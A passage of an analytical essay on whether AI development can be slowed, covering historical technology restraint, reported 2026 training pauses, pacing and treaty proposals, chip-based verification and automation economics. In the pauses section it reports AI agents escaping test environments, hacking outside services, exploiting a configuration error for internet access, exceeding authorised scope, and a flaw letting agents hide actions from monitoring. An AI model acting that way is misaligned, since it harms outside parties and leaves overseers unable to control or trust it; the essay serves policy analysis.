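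Restraint was unusually easy with CFCs. American officials calculated that the United States would gain from cutting its own CFCs even if no other country did, mainly because fewer Americans would get skin cancer. Holding back was the best choice whatever other countries did, and few people would say that about AI.

### Cloned and edited babies

Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. Many countries soon banned the cloning of human babies. The UN General Assembly called for a ban on all human cloning in 2005, in a non-binding declaration that passed by 84 votes to 34. The United States still has no federal law against human cloning. In 2002 a religious group claimed to have produced a cloned baby but never offered proof, and nobody has shown that a human clone exists.

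Human cloning is less certain to be feasible. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts. When Chinese scientists cloned monkeys two decades later, they implanted 79 embryos and got two healthy babies. Attempts to clone people would probably lead to many miscarriages and sick children. Human cloning has stayed unused partly because cloning works badly, but also because hardly anyone has been willing to find out how to improve it.

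In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of human embryos, making changes that the children could pass on to their own children. He had altered a gene in twin girls to make them resistant to HIV, and a third edited child was born later. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan. China then made the practice a specific crime.

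He Jiankui's creation of gene-edited twins shows that a small team can break a norm in secret. He used a forged ethics approval, and the world found out only after the twins were born. But the breach didn't start a race. Seven years later, no other scientist had publicly claimed to have produced an edited baby, and more than 70 countries prohibit the practice. Pressure to allow it may be growing, though, because in 2025 a start-up called Preventive announced that it had raised $30 million for research into editing embryos safely.

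### Mirror bacteria

Many molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and organisms on Earth use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such a bacterium might escape the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and that few natural predators could digest it. If it could find enough food, it might spread without limit. The group included researchers who had hoped to make mirror cells, and they recommended that nobody build one unless new evidence showed it was safe.

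It is too early to call mirror bacteria a case of successful restraint. The scientists thought a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away, so nobody has yet had the ability to make one and chosen not to. Drug companies can also make useful mirror-image molecules by chemistry, without a living cell. But the people best placed to do the work decided against it before companies, investors or armies had a stake in it.

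| Technology | Temptation | How people restrained it | Since | Known breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Cheap mass killing | One country's decision, then a treaty without inspections | 1969 | A vast Soviet programme; US accusations against North Korea |
| Spread of nuclear weapons | Deterrence and prestige | Treaty with inspections, alliances, pressure | 1970 | Iraq's secret programme; North Korea's bomb |
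| CFCs | Cheap, useful chemicals | Treaty with trade limits and aid | 1987 | Illegal production in China in the 2010s |
| Human cloning | A genetic copy; fame | National bans, professional norms | 1997 | None proven |
| Heritable gene editing | Healthier or enhanced children | National bans, professional norms | 2010s | Three children in China |
| Mirror bacteria | Scientific discovery | Scientists' own warning | 2024 | None known |

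### Does restraint work only where there are substitutes?

Barnett and colleagues, the founders of Mechanize, answer most of these cases by arguing that a technology is easy to constrain when something else does the job about as well and nearly as cheaply. Countries can do without nuclear power, for example, because they have coal, gas and dams. They propose testing whether people can control technology by looking at one with no replacement, such as nuclear weapons, which many countries built and stockpiled despite efforts to stop them.

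The objection explains many of these cases, because people had alternatives to what they gave up. Manufacturers replaced CFCs with other chemicals. Infertile couples have treatments other than cloning. The father of the twins whose embryos He Jiankui edited had HIV, but clinics could already prevent infection by washing the sperm. Nixon could give up germ weapons because the United States had hydrogen bombs. Many of the countries that decided against nuclear weapons relied on American ones. If superintelligence is more like the bomb than like CFCs, the United States and China are in the position of the great powers that built the bomb.

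But substitutes and superpower protection do not explain every case. The Soviet Union built the largest biological weapons programme in history even though it already had a far more powerful substitute in its thousands of nuclear warheads. South Africa had no superpower's protection when it dismantled its nuclear bombs. Its leaders had decided that the threats around them had receded, and they wanted to end the country's isolation.

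Substitutes can also result from restraint. Chemical companies looked for replacements for CFCs in the 1970s, largely stopped around 1980 when new regulation seemed unlikely, and started again when regulation returned to the agenda. Once a technology is gone, its replacement looks as if it had always been available. Drago makes a similar point about renewable energy, which governments subsidised long before it could compete. An American promise to defend South Korea can replace a South Korean nuclear bomb, but politicians had to create that promise.

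Cloning and gene editing can't settle the dispute, because both views predict restraint. Barnett and his co-founders say that cloning has substitutes and offers a slow, uncertain advantage. The same is true of gene editing, so their thesis predicts restraint in both cases. The view that people can hold back whatever they find sufficiently repugnant predicts it too.

The objection can be read as either of two predictions, and one is harder to refute than the other. The first is that every country able to build a decisive weapon will build it. This is false, because Germany, Japan, Sweden and many others could have built nuclear bombs and didn't. The second is that at least one country will build it. The atomic bomb fits this prediction, and only a decisive technology that nobody built could count against it. Even then, as Drago complained, a defender can say that the technology wouldn't have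 been decisive.

A fair test would use judgements made before anyone knew the outcome. Researchers could collect old military and commercial assessments, identify the technologies that experts expected to bring a large and rapid advantage with no good substitute, and count how many were built within, say, twenty years. If a large share stayed unbuilt, even though capable countries had kept working in the same field, that would seriously weaken the thesis. Researchers could start with Maas's list, but they would need to add technologies that nobody restrained.

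The difference between "every country" and "at least one" matters for AI. Nuclear restraint was incomplete, but Kennedy's successors were much better off with nine nuclear states than with 25. If the first superintelligence could dominate or destroy the world, however, one builder would be enough, and a supporter of racing would need only the weaker "at least one" version of the thesis. The supporter would still have to show that superintelligence would give its builder an advantage, as the bomb did because its owners could control it.

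### How AI compares

Six cases are too few for statistical analysis, and no single condition separates the successes from the failures. Restraint has generally worked better when few producers had to agree, when others could see what those producers were doing, when everyone shared the danger and when there was little money to be made.

AI should be easier to limit than most of these technologies in one respect, because it has few producers. A few dozen companies made nearly all the world's CFCs, and one of them, DuPont, made about a quarter. *On Inevitability* argues that the spread of nuclear weapons once looked much more inevitable than superintelligence does now, since countries as different as Indonesia, Sweden and Switzerland wanted the bomb and even North Korea built one. Only two countries are competing to build the best AI. This advantage may not last, because the cost of reproducing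 earlier AI results keeps falling.

Visibility probably explains much of the difference between nuclear and biological weapons. Enriching uranium takes large plants, and a nuclear test shakes the ground, while a germ weapons laboratory can pass for a vaccine factory. AI has features of both. Data centres are easy to see, but Korzekwa points out that one training an AI may look just like one updating a search engine.

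*The Closing Window* (2026) describes how governments could make AI development visible enough to restrain. They would move every large group of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and restrict research into more capable AI or into training methods that could evade the rules. People could go on using existing models. But once somebody had built a catastrophically dangerous model, monitoring AI would be less like tracking uranium and more like tracking germs, because governments would have to watch even small groups of chips that could run it. According to the paper, this might prove too difficult.

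Shared danger helped most in limiting CFCs, because the ozone layer protects everybody and scientists could measure the damage to it. Superintelligence would also endanger everybody if its builders lost control of it, but nobody can prove that danger with a comparable measurement.

Profit is the biggest obstacle to restraining AI. Maas finds that countries and companies gave up technologies more easily when the work was long, the payoff was uncertain and there was nothing to sell along the way. Unlike a half-finished nuclear aircraft, every step towards AGI has been a product. Korzekwa likewise expects companies to capture the value of AI more easily than that of nuclear power or geoengineering. None of the six cases involved giving up investment on the scale of the hundreds of billions of dollars that companies now put into AI each year. Maas also lists public aversion and having a single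 institution in charge of the work as factors that helped in the past, and finds both weaker or absent in AI.

The taboo on geoengineering research held while the field was small and a few respected scientists could set its direction. Research on mirror bacteria is at that stage today. AI already has a large body of research and many people who have built careers on it, so a similar norm among scientists would be harder to establish because it would have to stop work that is well under way.

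Finally, limits on AI may have to work better than limits on earlier technologies did. The risks of most earlier technologies grew with the number of copies. Two nuclear power stations produce about twice as much waste as one, so a rule that keeps half the stations from being built prevents about half the harm. Korzekwa warns that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. If so, norms and rules as strong as those on nuclear power would not be enough.

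## Can AI development be slowed now?

Between July and September 2026, two leading AI companies paused some of their training. They had no treaty, law or promise from competitors to rely on, so the pauses are a small but direct test of the claim that nothing can slow AI development.

### Three pauses and a shelved model

OpenAI paused first, after its agents escaped from a test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face and four other services that the company did not name, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for succeeding.

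OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives a second reason for the pause. OpenAI had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might cross the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. When it published the post on 18 August, many Astra workloads were still waiting for more secure systems, and the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold. Smaller training runs, other research and customer products continued. In a later post, *Path to Astra*, OpenAI said it had restarted the largest run on 28 August.

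Anthropic's models had also broken into outside systems during tests. On 31 August, the company said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This time it stopped training its most capable models altogether. It resumed on 1 October, 11 days later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it set teams of agents to attack its defences, and some of them escaped and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws before it resumed training.

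Outsiders could not confirm that the repairs were good enough. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two groups that evaluate AI safety, had found several weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the groups that it had patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this claim.

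The company also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The decision keeps the model from the public, but the company still has it and can learn from it.

The pauses show that a company in the race can stop, but they are much weaker evidence that one could stop for long. OpenAI's two training pauses lasted a total of 25 days, and much of its other work continued. The company also had selfish reasons to pause, since another attack on outsiders could have brought lawsuits and investigations. A few weeks of delay may have harmed it less than a second accident, whatever its competitors did. Pauses this short don't show what a company would do if holding back meant losing its place among the leading companies.

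The pauses also show that a company can stop only its most dangerous work. A government that wanted to slow AI could do the same, for example by restricting reinforcement learning on models that can use the internet and leaving chatbots alone. Safety measures can slow a company even without a pause. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

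### A pledge that depends on competitors

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company requires as its models grow more powerful, once included a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. A new version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

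This is good evidence for the no-restraint premise as it applies to one company acting alone. Anthropic presents itself as the careful developer, and it gave up its strictest promise before keeping it had required much sacrifice. The change makes sense in a stag hunt, where holding back is wise only if others do the same. But if every leading company adopts Anthropic's condition and they are only weeks apart, none has a significant lead, so none pauses, even if all would like to.

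A government can solve this problem at home with a rule that binds all its companies at once, but the US government has refused to. Trump rejected a slowdown in September, and at a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). His refusal makes a slowdown less likely but doesn't show that one would fail, because nobody has tried such a rule.

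Many of the people who build AI want the government to be able to slow it. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to develop the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. This is a smaller request than asking the government to slow the research. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, cites the letter in its own recommendations.

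### Amodei's three steps

In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) borrows the letter's phrase and gives two reasons for changing his mind about speed. AI had begun to help build the next generation of AI, so progress had accelerated sharply since the summer. The attack on Hugging Face had also convinced him that a more capable swarm with similar goals could do catastrophic damage.

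He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because researchers could not have used the time well. The models of that period could barely act on their own or deceive anyone, and he compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn from today's models how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. He therefore proposes to slow the growth of capabilities without halting training, so that companies have time to make their models safe and outsiders can check that they have. His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order.

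1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the access that an employee has. They check how the company trains its models as well as the finished product, and they report incidents. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance unchecked. Some of these agreements would be legally difficult, so they need government support.
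3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the others comply.

The first step makes the second more credible, because without embedded evaluators, a company's competitors can rely only on its own claim that it has slowed down. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and has since begun working with embedded evaluators.

Until the third step succeeds, Chinese companies can still go at full speed, and the democracies can slow down only as much as their lead allows. To protect that lead, besides limits on chip sales and distillation, Amodei asks Washington to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad, according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* also lists stronger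 protection against model theft.

These measures may hinder the third step. Stan's title indicates that Beijing took the proposal as a plan to contain China. But China would have more to gain from a deal if it expected to fall further behind. Amodei is betting that the pressure will help more than the resentment hurts, though he has little evidence either way so far.

At the end of November, Amodei (2026) turned the plan into an outline for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The outline has five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from taking over its own development entirely, and pacing the frontier. He still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He must mean a general halt, since his own company had paused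 some of its training that summer.

Amodei also defends Anthropic's place at the front, arguing that when a leading company adopts a safety practice, job applicants and customers begin to expect the same from its competitors. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that this strategy draws other companies into two races, one towards safety and one towards superintelligence. In thezvi's view, this is worthwhile only if the best safety practices are good enough for a superintelligence, and they are far from good enough.

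### A year or two of delay, half a year of lead

Amodei thinks "an extra year or two" before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used it well. But 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the American lead over China at only six and a half months across dozens of tests.

If China's speed stays the same, the United States can delay reaching the critical level by no more than its lead. The table shows how far different leads would fall short.

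| Lead over China | Shortfall for a one-year delay | Shortfall for a two-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 6.5 months (now) | 5.5 months | 17.5 months |
| 13.5 months (if China couldn't follow American methods) | None | 10.5 months |
| 12 to 24 months (Anthropic's hope for 2028) | None | Up to 12 months |

The second row uses ChinaTalk's estimate of how far behind China would be without American work to learn from. The third comes from Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028*. According to a summary on gu-log (2026), the company believes that the United States and its allies could have such a lead by 2028 if they quickly closed the loopholes in chip controls and deterred distillation. But Amodei worries that a swarm of agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months of September 2026, so the extra lead might arrive after the danger it was meant to help with.

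The United States could also delay for longer if China slowed down too. ChinaTalk compares Chinese companies to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind the leader, sheltered from the wind. If the leader slows down, so does the rider behind. Suppose that the United States would reach the critical level in 12 months at full speed, and that China, at its present speed, would get there 6.5 months later, after 18.5 months. If an American slowdown reduced China's speed by a quarter, China would need almost 25 months, and the United States could delay by nearly 13 months without falling behind. For a delay of two years, China would have to lose almost half its speed.

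How much China would slow depends on what American companies give up. In one of two scenarios that ChinaTalk considers, the government limits companies' computing power or their use of AI to automate research. ChinaTalk expects the companies to lose a large part of their lead but probably not all of it, because each further step in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last. If a step takes ten times as much, for example, a company that gives up half its computing power falls behind by only about a third of a step. The United States also has a lot of computing power to give up, since it has roughly 16 times as much for AI as China does, according to 80,000 Hours.

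Limits on automated research are harder to judge. If AI is now the main reason American companies are speeding up, as Amodei believes, giving up its help with research could put them at a much greater disadvantage than giving up some chips, unless Chinese companies gave it up too.

Delaying only the release of new models would probably preserve the American lead and might even widen it. But capabilities inside the companies would grow as fast as before. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so delaying releases would not have stopped them.

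Others think that a year or two is far too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, writes for the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress. He believes that making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown, and that the United States therefore probably needs a deal with China. He and Amodei disagree mostly about how long it will take to learn to align a superintelligence. The United States might manage almost alone if one year is enough, but nobody forecasts an American lead long enough to cover ten years of work.

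### Counting chips and checking what they do

An agreement between the United States and China would have to limit something that both sides can check. They can't inspect ideas, and anyone can copy data, so most proposals focus on chips. Chips supply computing power, which Anthropic calls the most important ingredient of frontier AI.

A few companies control the supply of advanced chips. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells the machines that print the finest patterns on silicon. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of the best AI chips, and three companies make nearly all the fast memory those chips need. Inspectors at these companies could count each new chip and track it to a registered data centre.

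American export controls have shown that who uses a chip matters more than where it is. Chinese companies have rented American chips in other countries' data centres. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, the US government announced a rule on 16 November that requires licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States. An agreement would have to track a data centre's customers as well as its owner.

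Inspectors would also have to find out what the chips are doing. Yonadav Shavit suggested a method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally save a record of the model it was working on. The developer would keep enough information about each training run to account for those records, and inspectors would check the records from a sample of chips against that information.

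The sample could be quite small. If a fraction *f* of the registered chips took part in a forbidden run, and inspectors check *n* chips at random, their chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If the run used 1% of the chips, checking a random sample of 300 would catch it about 95% of the time. This works only for chips on the register. Inspectors would have to look for a secret data centre full of smuggled or home-made chips in other ways, such as by tracking electricity use and listening to whistleblowers.

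Newer training methods are also harder to recognise. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time producing answers, as it does when serving customers, so an inspector would need to see whether the answers are being used to change the model. Developers have also learned to train one model across several sites that exchange data only occasionally, so a large training run doesn't have to happen in a single building.

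Better algorithms would slowly weaken any limit based on computing power. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. If a cap allowed only a hundredth of the computing power a dangerous model needs today, and that rate continued, such a model could be trained within the cap in about four and a half years. An agreement therefore has to lower its cap over time or slow research on better algorithms.

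### How much to stop, and when

Under MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of what Epoch AI estimates GPT-4's training used. Like the plan in *The Closing Window*, the treaty would also ban some research but leave existing models in use.

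Any group of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s, a Nvidia chip from 2022, would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s working at a realistic rate perform about 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, so they would take

10²⁴ / (6.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds

or about five years, to reach the limit. A hundred such groups linked together could in principle do it in under three weeks. Each group would draw only about 20 kilowatts, which an ordinary office building can supply, so power bills would hardly give it away.

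The draft is strict because MIRI thinks one escaped superintelligence would be enough to end humanity. Someone who thinks that risk is lower will see a ban on research as a very large sacrifice, especially since governments would have to monitor scientists as well as machines. MIRI itself says the political will for such an agreement doesn't yet exist.

The AI Futures Project also favors a deal with China to slow down, which it sets out in *AI 2040: Plan A*. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show Beijing that it is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks fail and China seems determined to build superintelligence regardless, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing the race, while trying to slow China down. This fallback, which he calls Plan B, is close to what Amodei recommends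 now, but Lifland would try for a treaty first.

If the United States paused first, it would give up part of its lead before it knew whether China would agree. In a stag hunt, though, a visible sacrifice is more convincing than a promise, because a country that meant to race would be less willing to make that sacrifice.

The philosopher William MacAskill has proposed a global convention to govern the intelligence explosion, at which countries would negotiate rules once AI begins to greatly accelerate its own development. Governments that doubt the danger today could sign up without accepting a limit now. But by the time the convention met, each country might think it was close to winning and so have the least reason to compromise. Someone would also have to decide when to convene it, and a company whose AI had just started to improve itself might prefer not to disclose that.

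IFP asks for much less. It recommends that the United States use its talks with China to draft joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and prepare ways to verify them, so the two countries could make an agreement later if they wanted one. This commits neither country to a slowdown, and a supporter of racing could accept it as insurance. All the treaty proposals depend on such preparation, because inspectors can't start work until someone has built and tested their tools.

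### What governments and companies have signed

On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary and has no legal force, although Trump called it morally binding. Amodei welcomes it because it supports steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The commitments concern how companies supervise their work, so a company could keep all of them and still train new models as fast as its chips allowed.

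Four days earlier, Washington had announced an agreement with China that set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House called the subject "SI" and the Chinese government called it "AI" (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the dialogue was due to meet by November.

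Treasury Secretary Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping people in command of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected them to alert each other directly to serious incidents, and warned against illusions about their differences. None of these measures would require either country to slow down or to let anyone inspect a data centre.

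ChinaTechNews compares the incident channel to the nuclear hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in June 1963. The hotline didn't limit any weapons, but less than two months later they signed a treaty that banned most nuclear tests. This shows that a modest agreement to talk can come shortly before a real limit, though the hotline didn't cause the treaty.

When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety. Three days earlier Washington had issued its new chip rule, and China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures. The Chinese account of the meeting did not mention chips, according to Head Topics. Trump told Fox News the same week that Nvidia might sell China its Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. Such sales would weaken the controls that Amodei's plan depends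 on, and Trump has not asked for any limit on Chinese AI in return. The two leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

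## Choosing what kind of technology is built

Governments, companies and researchers can influence which technologies come first, what they are designed to do and who controls them, even if the US and China never agree to slow AI down. Much of this doesn't require a rival's consent, so someone who thinks no agreement could hold can still accept this argument.

### The order of inventions

Nick Bostrom proposed in *Existential Risks* (2002) trying to delay dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. He called this differential technological development. In biology, for example, he wanted vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors to arrive before new weapons.

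Like many supporters of racing, Bostrom thought it was probably impossible to stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential. But he thought people could still affect how fast each technology develops, and perhaps which comes first. That influence need not be used to hold AI back. In 2002 he thought it would be good to get superintelligence early, because it could help with other dangers such as self-replicating nanomachines.

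The order of two inventions is often an accident. Sandberg points out in *Differential Technology Development* that nothing forced people to cross the oceans before they had vaccines. Chinese records describe smallpox inoculation from 1549, a few decades after European ships carried the disease to the Americas. If Europeans and Americans had known the method a century earlier, many people might have survived.

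Helpful technologies also have an advantage over bans. A ban fails if one party ignores it, but one willing funder is enough to start a project, which is the unilateralist's curse in reverse. If ten funders each have an independent 20% chance of backing a useful vaccine, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%.

### What subsidies did for solar power

Solar power is the usual example of a safer technology that governments brought forward on purpose. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, give these figures for a typical panel and the factory that made it:

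| | 1980 | 2001 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per watt (2015 dollars) | $29.07 | $4.08 | $1.08 |
| Share of sunlight turned into electricity | 8% | 13% | 15.2% |
| Factory output per year (megawatts) | 1 | 13.3 | 1,000 |

Panels have become about 20% cheaper each time the total capacity ever installed has doubled. At that rate, the fall between 2001 and 2012 takes six doublings:

$4.08 × 0.8⁶ ≈ $1.07

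Six doublings mean 64 times as much capacity, and somebody had to buy those panels while electricity from coal was cheaper. Early buyers pay the high price and later buyers benefit, so few people want to go first. Governments paid the difference. In 2000, for example, Germany began guaranteeing owners of solar panels a high fixed price for their electricity for twenty years.

Because cheaper solar panels also sell better, rising sales alone don't show what made the price fall. Kavlak and her co-authors therefore broke the cost of a panel into parts, such as silicon, other materials and factory costs, and worked out how much each change had saved. Public and private research lowered the cost most over the whole period, and after 2001 bigger factories lowered it almost as much. The researchers conclude that policies to expand the market caused a large share of the fall, mainly because a growing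 market gave companies a reason to pay for research and build bigger factories.

Early orders from the US Navy had helped light-water reactors in much the same way, but the Navy was buying submarines and had no plan to shape the electricity market. Governments chose solar power as the technology they wanted to become cheap, and it did.

But the world has not abandoned fossil fuels. According to the Energy Institute's *Global electrification reaches tipping point as energy demand hits record highs* (2026), solar generation grew by 30% in 2025, and power stations produced less electricity from fossil fuels than the year before. Yet the world's supply of every major energy source, including coal, oil and gas, reached a record, and emissions from energy rose by 1.1%. Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world’s largest source* puts the fossil share of primary energy at 86.2%, a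 record low. This measure overstates the importance of fossil fuels because it counts all the energy in the fuel, including what engines and power stations waste as heat.

Subsidies made solar power a cheap substitute for coal, but they didn't eliminate coal. For the climate, partial success is worth a lot, because each tonne of coal left in the ground reduces the harm. With superintelligence it may be worth much less, since one uncontrolled system could cause a disaster. Solar power also needed decades of support, and many forecasters expect AGI within ten years.

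### The Collingridge dilemma

A government that wants to steer a technology has to choose early, when it knows least. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is young, people can change it easily but can't foresee its effects. By the time they can see the effects, companies and customers depend on the technology, laws are built around it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

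A company that has trained a new AI model faces the dilemma when it decides whether to publish the weights. Before publication it can still keep them private, but it doesn't know whether people will use the model mostly for research or for breaking into computers. A year later it may have good evidence, but by then thousands of people have copies it can't take back.

Collingridge recommended choices that are easy to reverse. A company with a new AI model could first offer it only through its own servers, watch how people use it, and publish the weights later if little goes wrong. Until it publishes them, it can still cut off a customer or shut the service down. But outside researchers can't study the model as freely in the meantime, and everyone who uses it depends on the company. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) reaches a similar recommendation with a mathematical model in which limits on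 a technology's scale are relaxed as people learn about its risks. If harms are harder to repair at a larger scale, delaying expansion helps people both learn about them and repair them.

Reversible choices can't deal with every danger. *Ethics Readiness of Technology* (2025) gives the example of a large quantum computer, which could break much of today's encryption no matter how flexible the computer's design was. Foresight worked better here than Collingridge's dilemma would suggest, because the threat follows directly from what such a computer does. Cryptographers could therefore develop new encryption before anyone had built such a computer.

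Other effects are much harder to predict. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev studied how surfaces reflect radar waves. Soviet censors saw no military value in his work and let him publish it, and American engineers later used it to design a stealth bomber. Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, said it would make war impossible. Sandberg reasonably concludes that prediction works best when a danger comes from a technology's defining feature, or when the technology improves in small steps. Some effects of AI, such as its use in fraud, meet those conditions. AI's effect on jobs is harder to foresee, partly because it depends on what companies try to build.

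### Assisting workers or replacing them

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue in *Power and Progress* (2023) that new technology makes most people better off only if somebody steers it that way. A machine that gives workers new tasks, or makes them better at their old ones, gives employers a reason to hire them and pay them more, while one that only takes over tasks can raise profits without raising wages. Acemoglu and Johnson especially criticize automation that saves an employer money but barely raises productivity, such as self-checkout tills, where customers do the cashier's work.

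Acemoglu and two colleagues argue that American taxes encourage the wrong kind of machine. They estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labour at more than 25% and equipment and software at about 5%. Suppose a task costs $100 if a person does it and $110 if a machine does. Adding those rates to the costs, which is a simplification, brings them to $125 for the person and $115.50 for the machine. The company buys the machine, even though it costs more before tax. Equal tax rates would reverse that decision without a ban on the machine.

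Acemoglu and Johnson would also subsidise technology that assists workers, but officials would find it hard to know what to subsidise. Whether a tool assists or replaces people depends on demand for their work as well as on the tool's design. A program that lets an accountant do twice as much work assists that accountant, but if customers don't want more accounting, it also lets the firm dismiss half its staff.

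Drago thinks the market can partly shape which kind of AI is built. As companies automate jobs, he expects people to pay for AI that keeps them employable. Those customers would outnumber the companies that buy automation, so the makers of tools that assist workers could learn faster and cut their prices, as solar manufacturers did. He also thinks a few researchers could change the direction of AI, because talent is so scarce that Meta reportedly offered one person more than a billion dollars.

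He acknowledges that his plan has a deadline. People who have lost their wages can't buy tools to compete for jobs, so if automation moves quickly, the market for these tools may disappear before it has grown. That weakens his comparison with solar power, because coal plants didn't make solar's customers poorer.

Barnett and colleagues at Mechanize call the choice between assisting and replacing workers a false one. They accept that AI will mostly assist people in the short run, because it can't yet do whole jobs. In the long run, they say, systems that do the entire job will win because they are far more productive. In their example, a person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, so the number of people limits how many rooms get clean. But a factory could make a thousand robots that clean a thousand rooms at once with no workers.

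The example shows why full automation would be very valuable if it worked well, but it leaves out the cost of mistakes. Suppose a cleaner with good equipment costs $15 a room and a robot costs $10, but each robot failure causes $100 of damage. The robot is cheaper only if it fails in fewer than one room in twenty. Mistakes in surgery or air traffic control do far more harm, so a machine would have to be much more reliable. Mechanize can reply that machines keep improving and people don't. That is a good argument about the long run, but it is little help in estimating how long the improvement will take.

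The history of chess supports Mechanize's argument. For some years after computers beat the best human players in the 1990s, a person working with a computer could still beat a computer alone. As the programs improved, the person stopped adding anything. But chess has an exact definition of winning, whereas a lawyer or a nurse often has to find out what somebody wants.

Researchers could run the same comparison in ordinary jobs. Every year they would give one set of real tasks to AI alone and to people working with the same AI, then compare the cost of each acceptable result, including the cost of fixing mistakes. If people's contribution shrinks to nothing in one occupation after another, Mechanize is right about productivity. If it stays large in many occupations even as the models improve, Drago and the two economists have a strong case. The researchers would also have to account for investment.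 If investors put ten times as much into replacing workers as into assisting them, AI alone might do better only because of that spending, as with the reactors.

Even clear evidence that full automation is cheaper wouldn't make it inevitable. A country can require a doctor to sign a prescription or a pilot to sit in the cockpit, and accept the expense. Competition limits how much expense it can accept, because a country that did this in every industry would fall behind. How much people could lose also matters to this choice. According to Drago, Barnett guessed before co-founding Mechanize that there was a one-in-three chance of wages falling below subsistence within 20 years. Mechanize expects taxes and welfare to share out the wealth, but Drago fears that governments would have less reason to care for people whose work they no longer needed.

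### Building defences first

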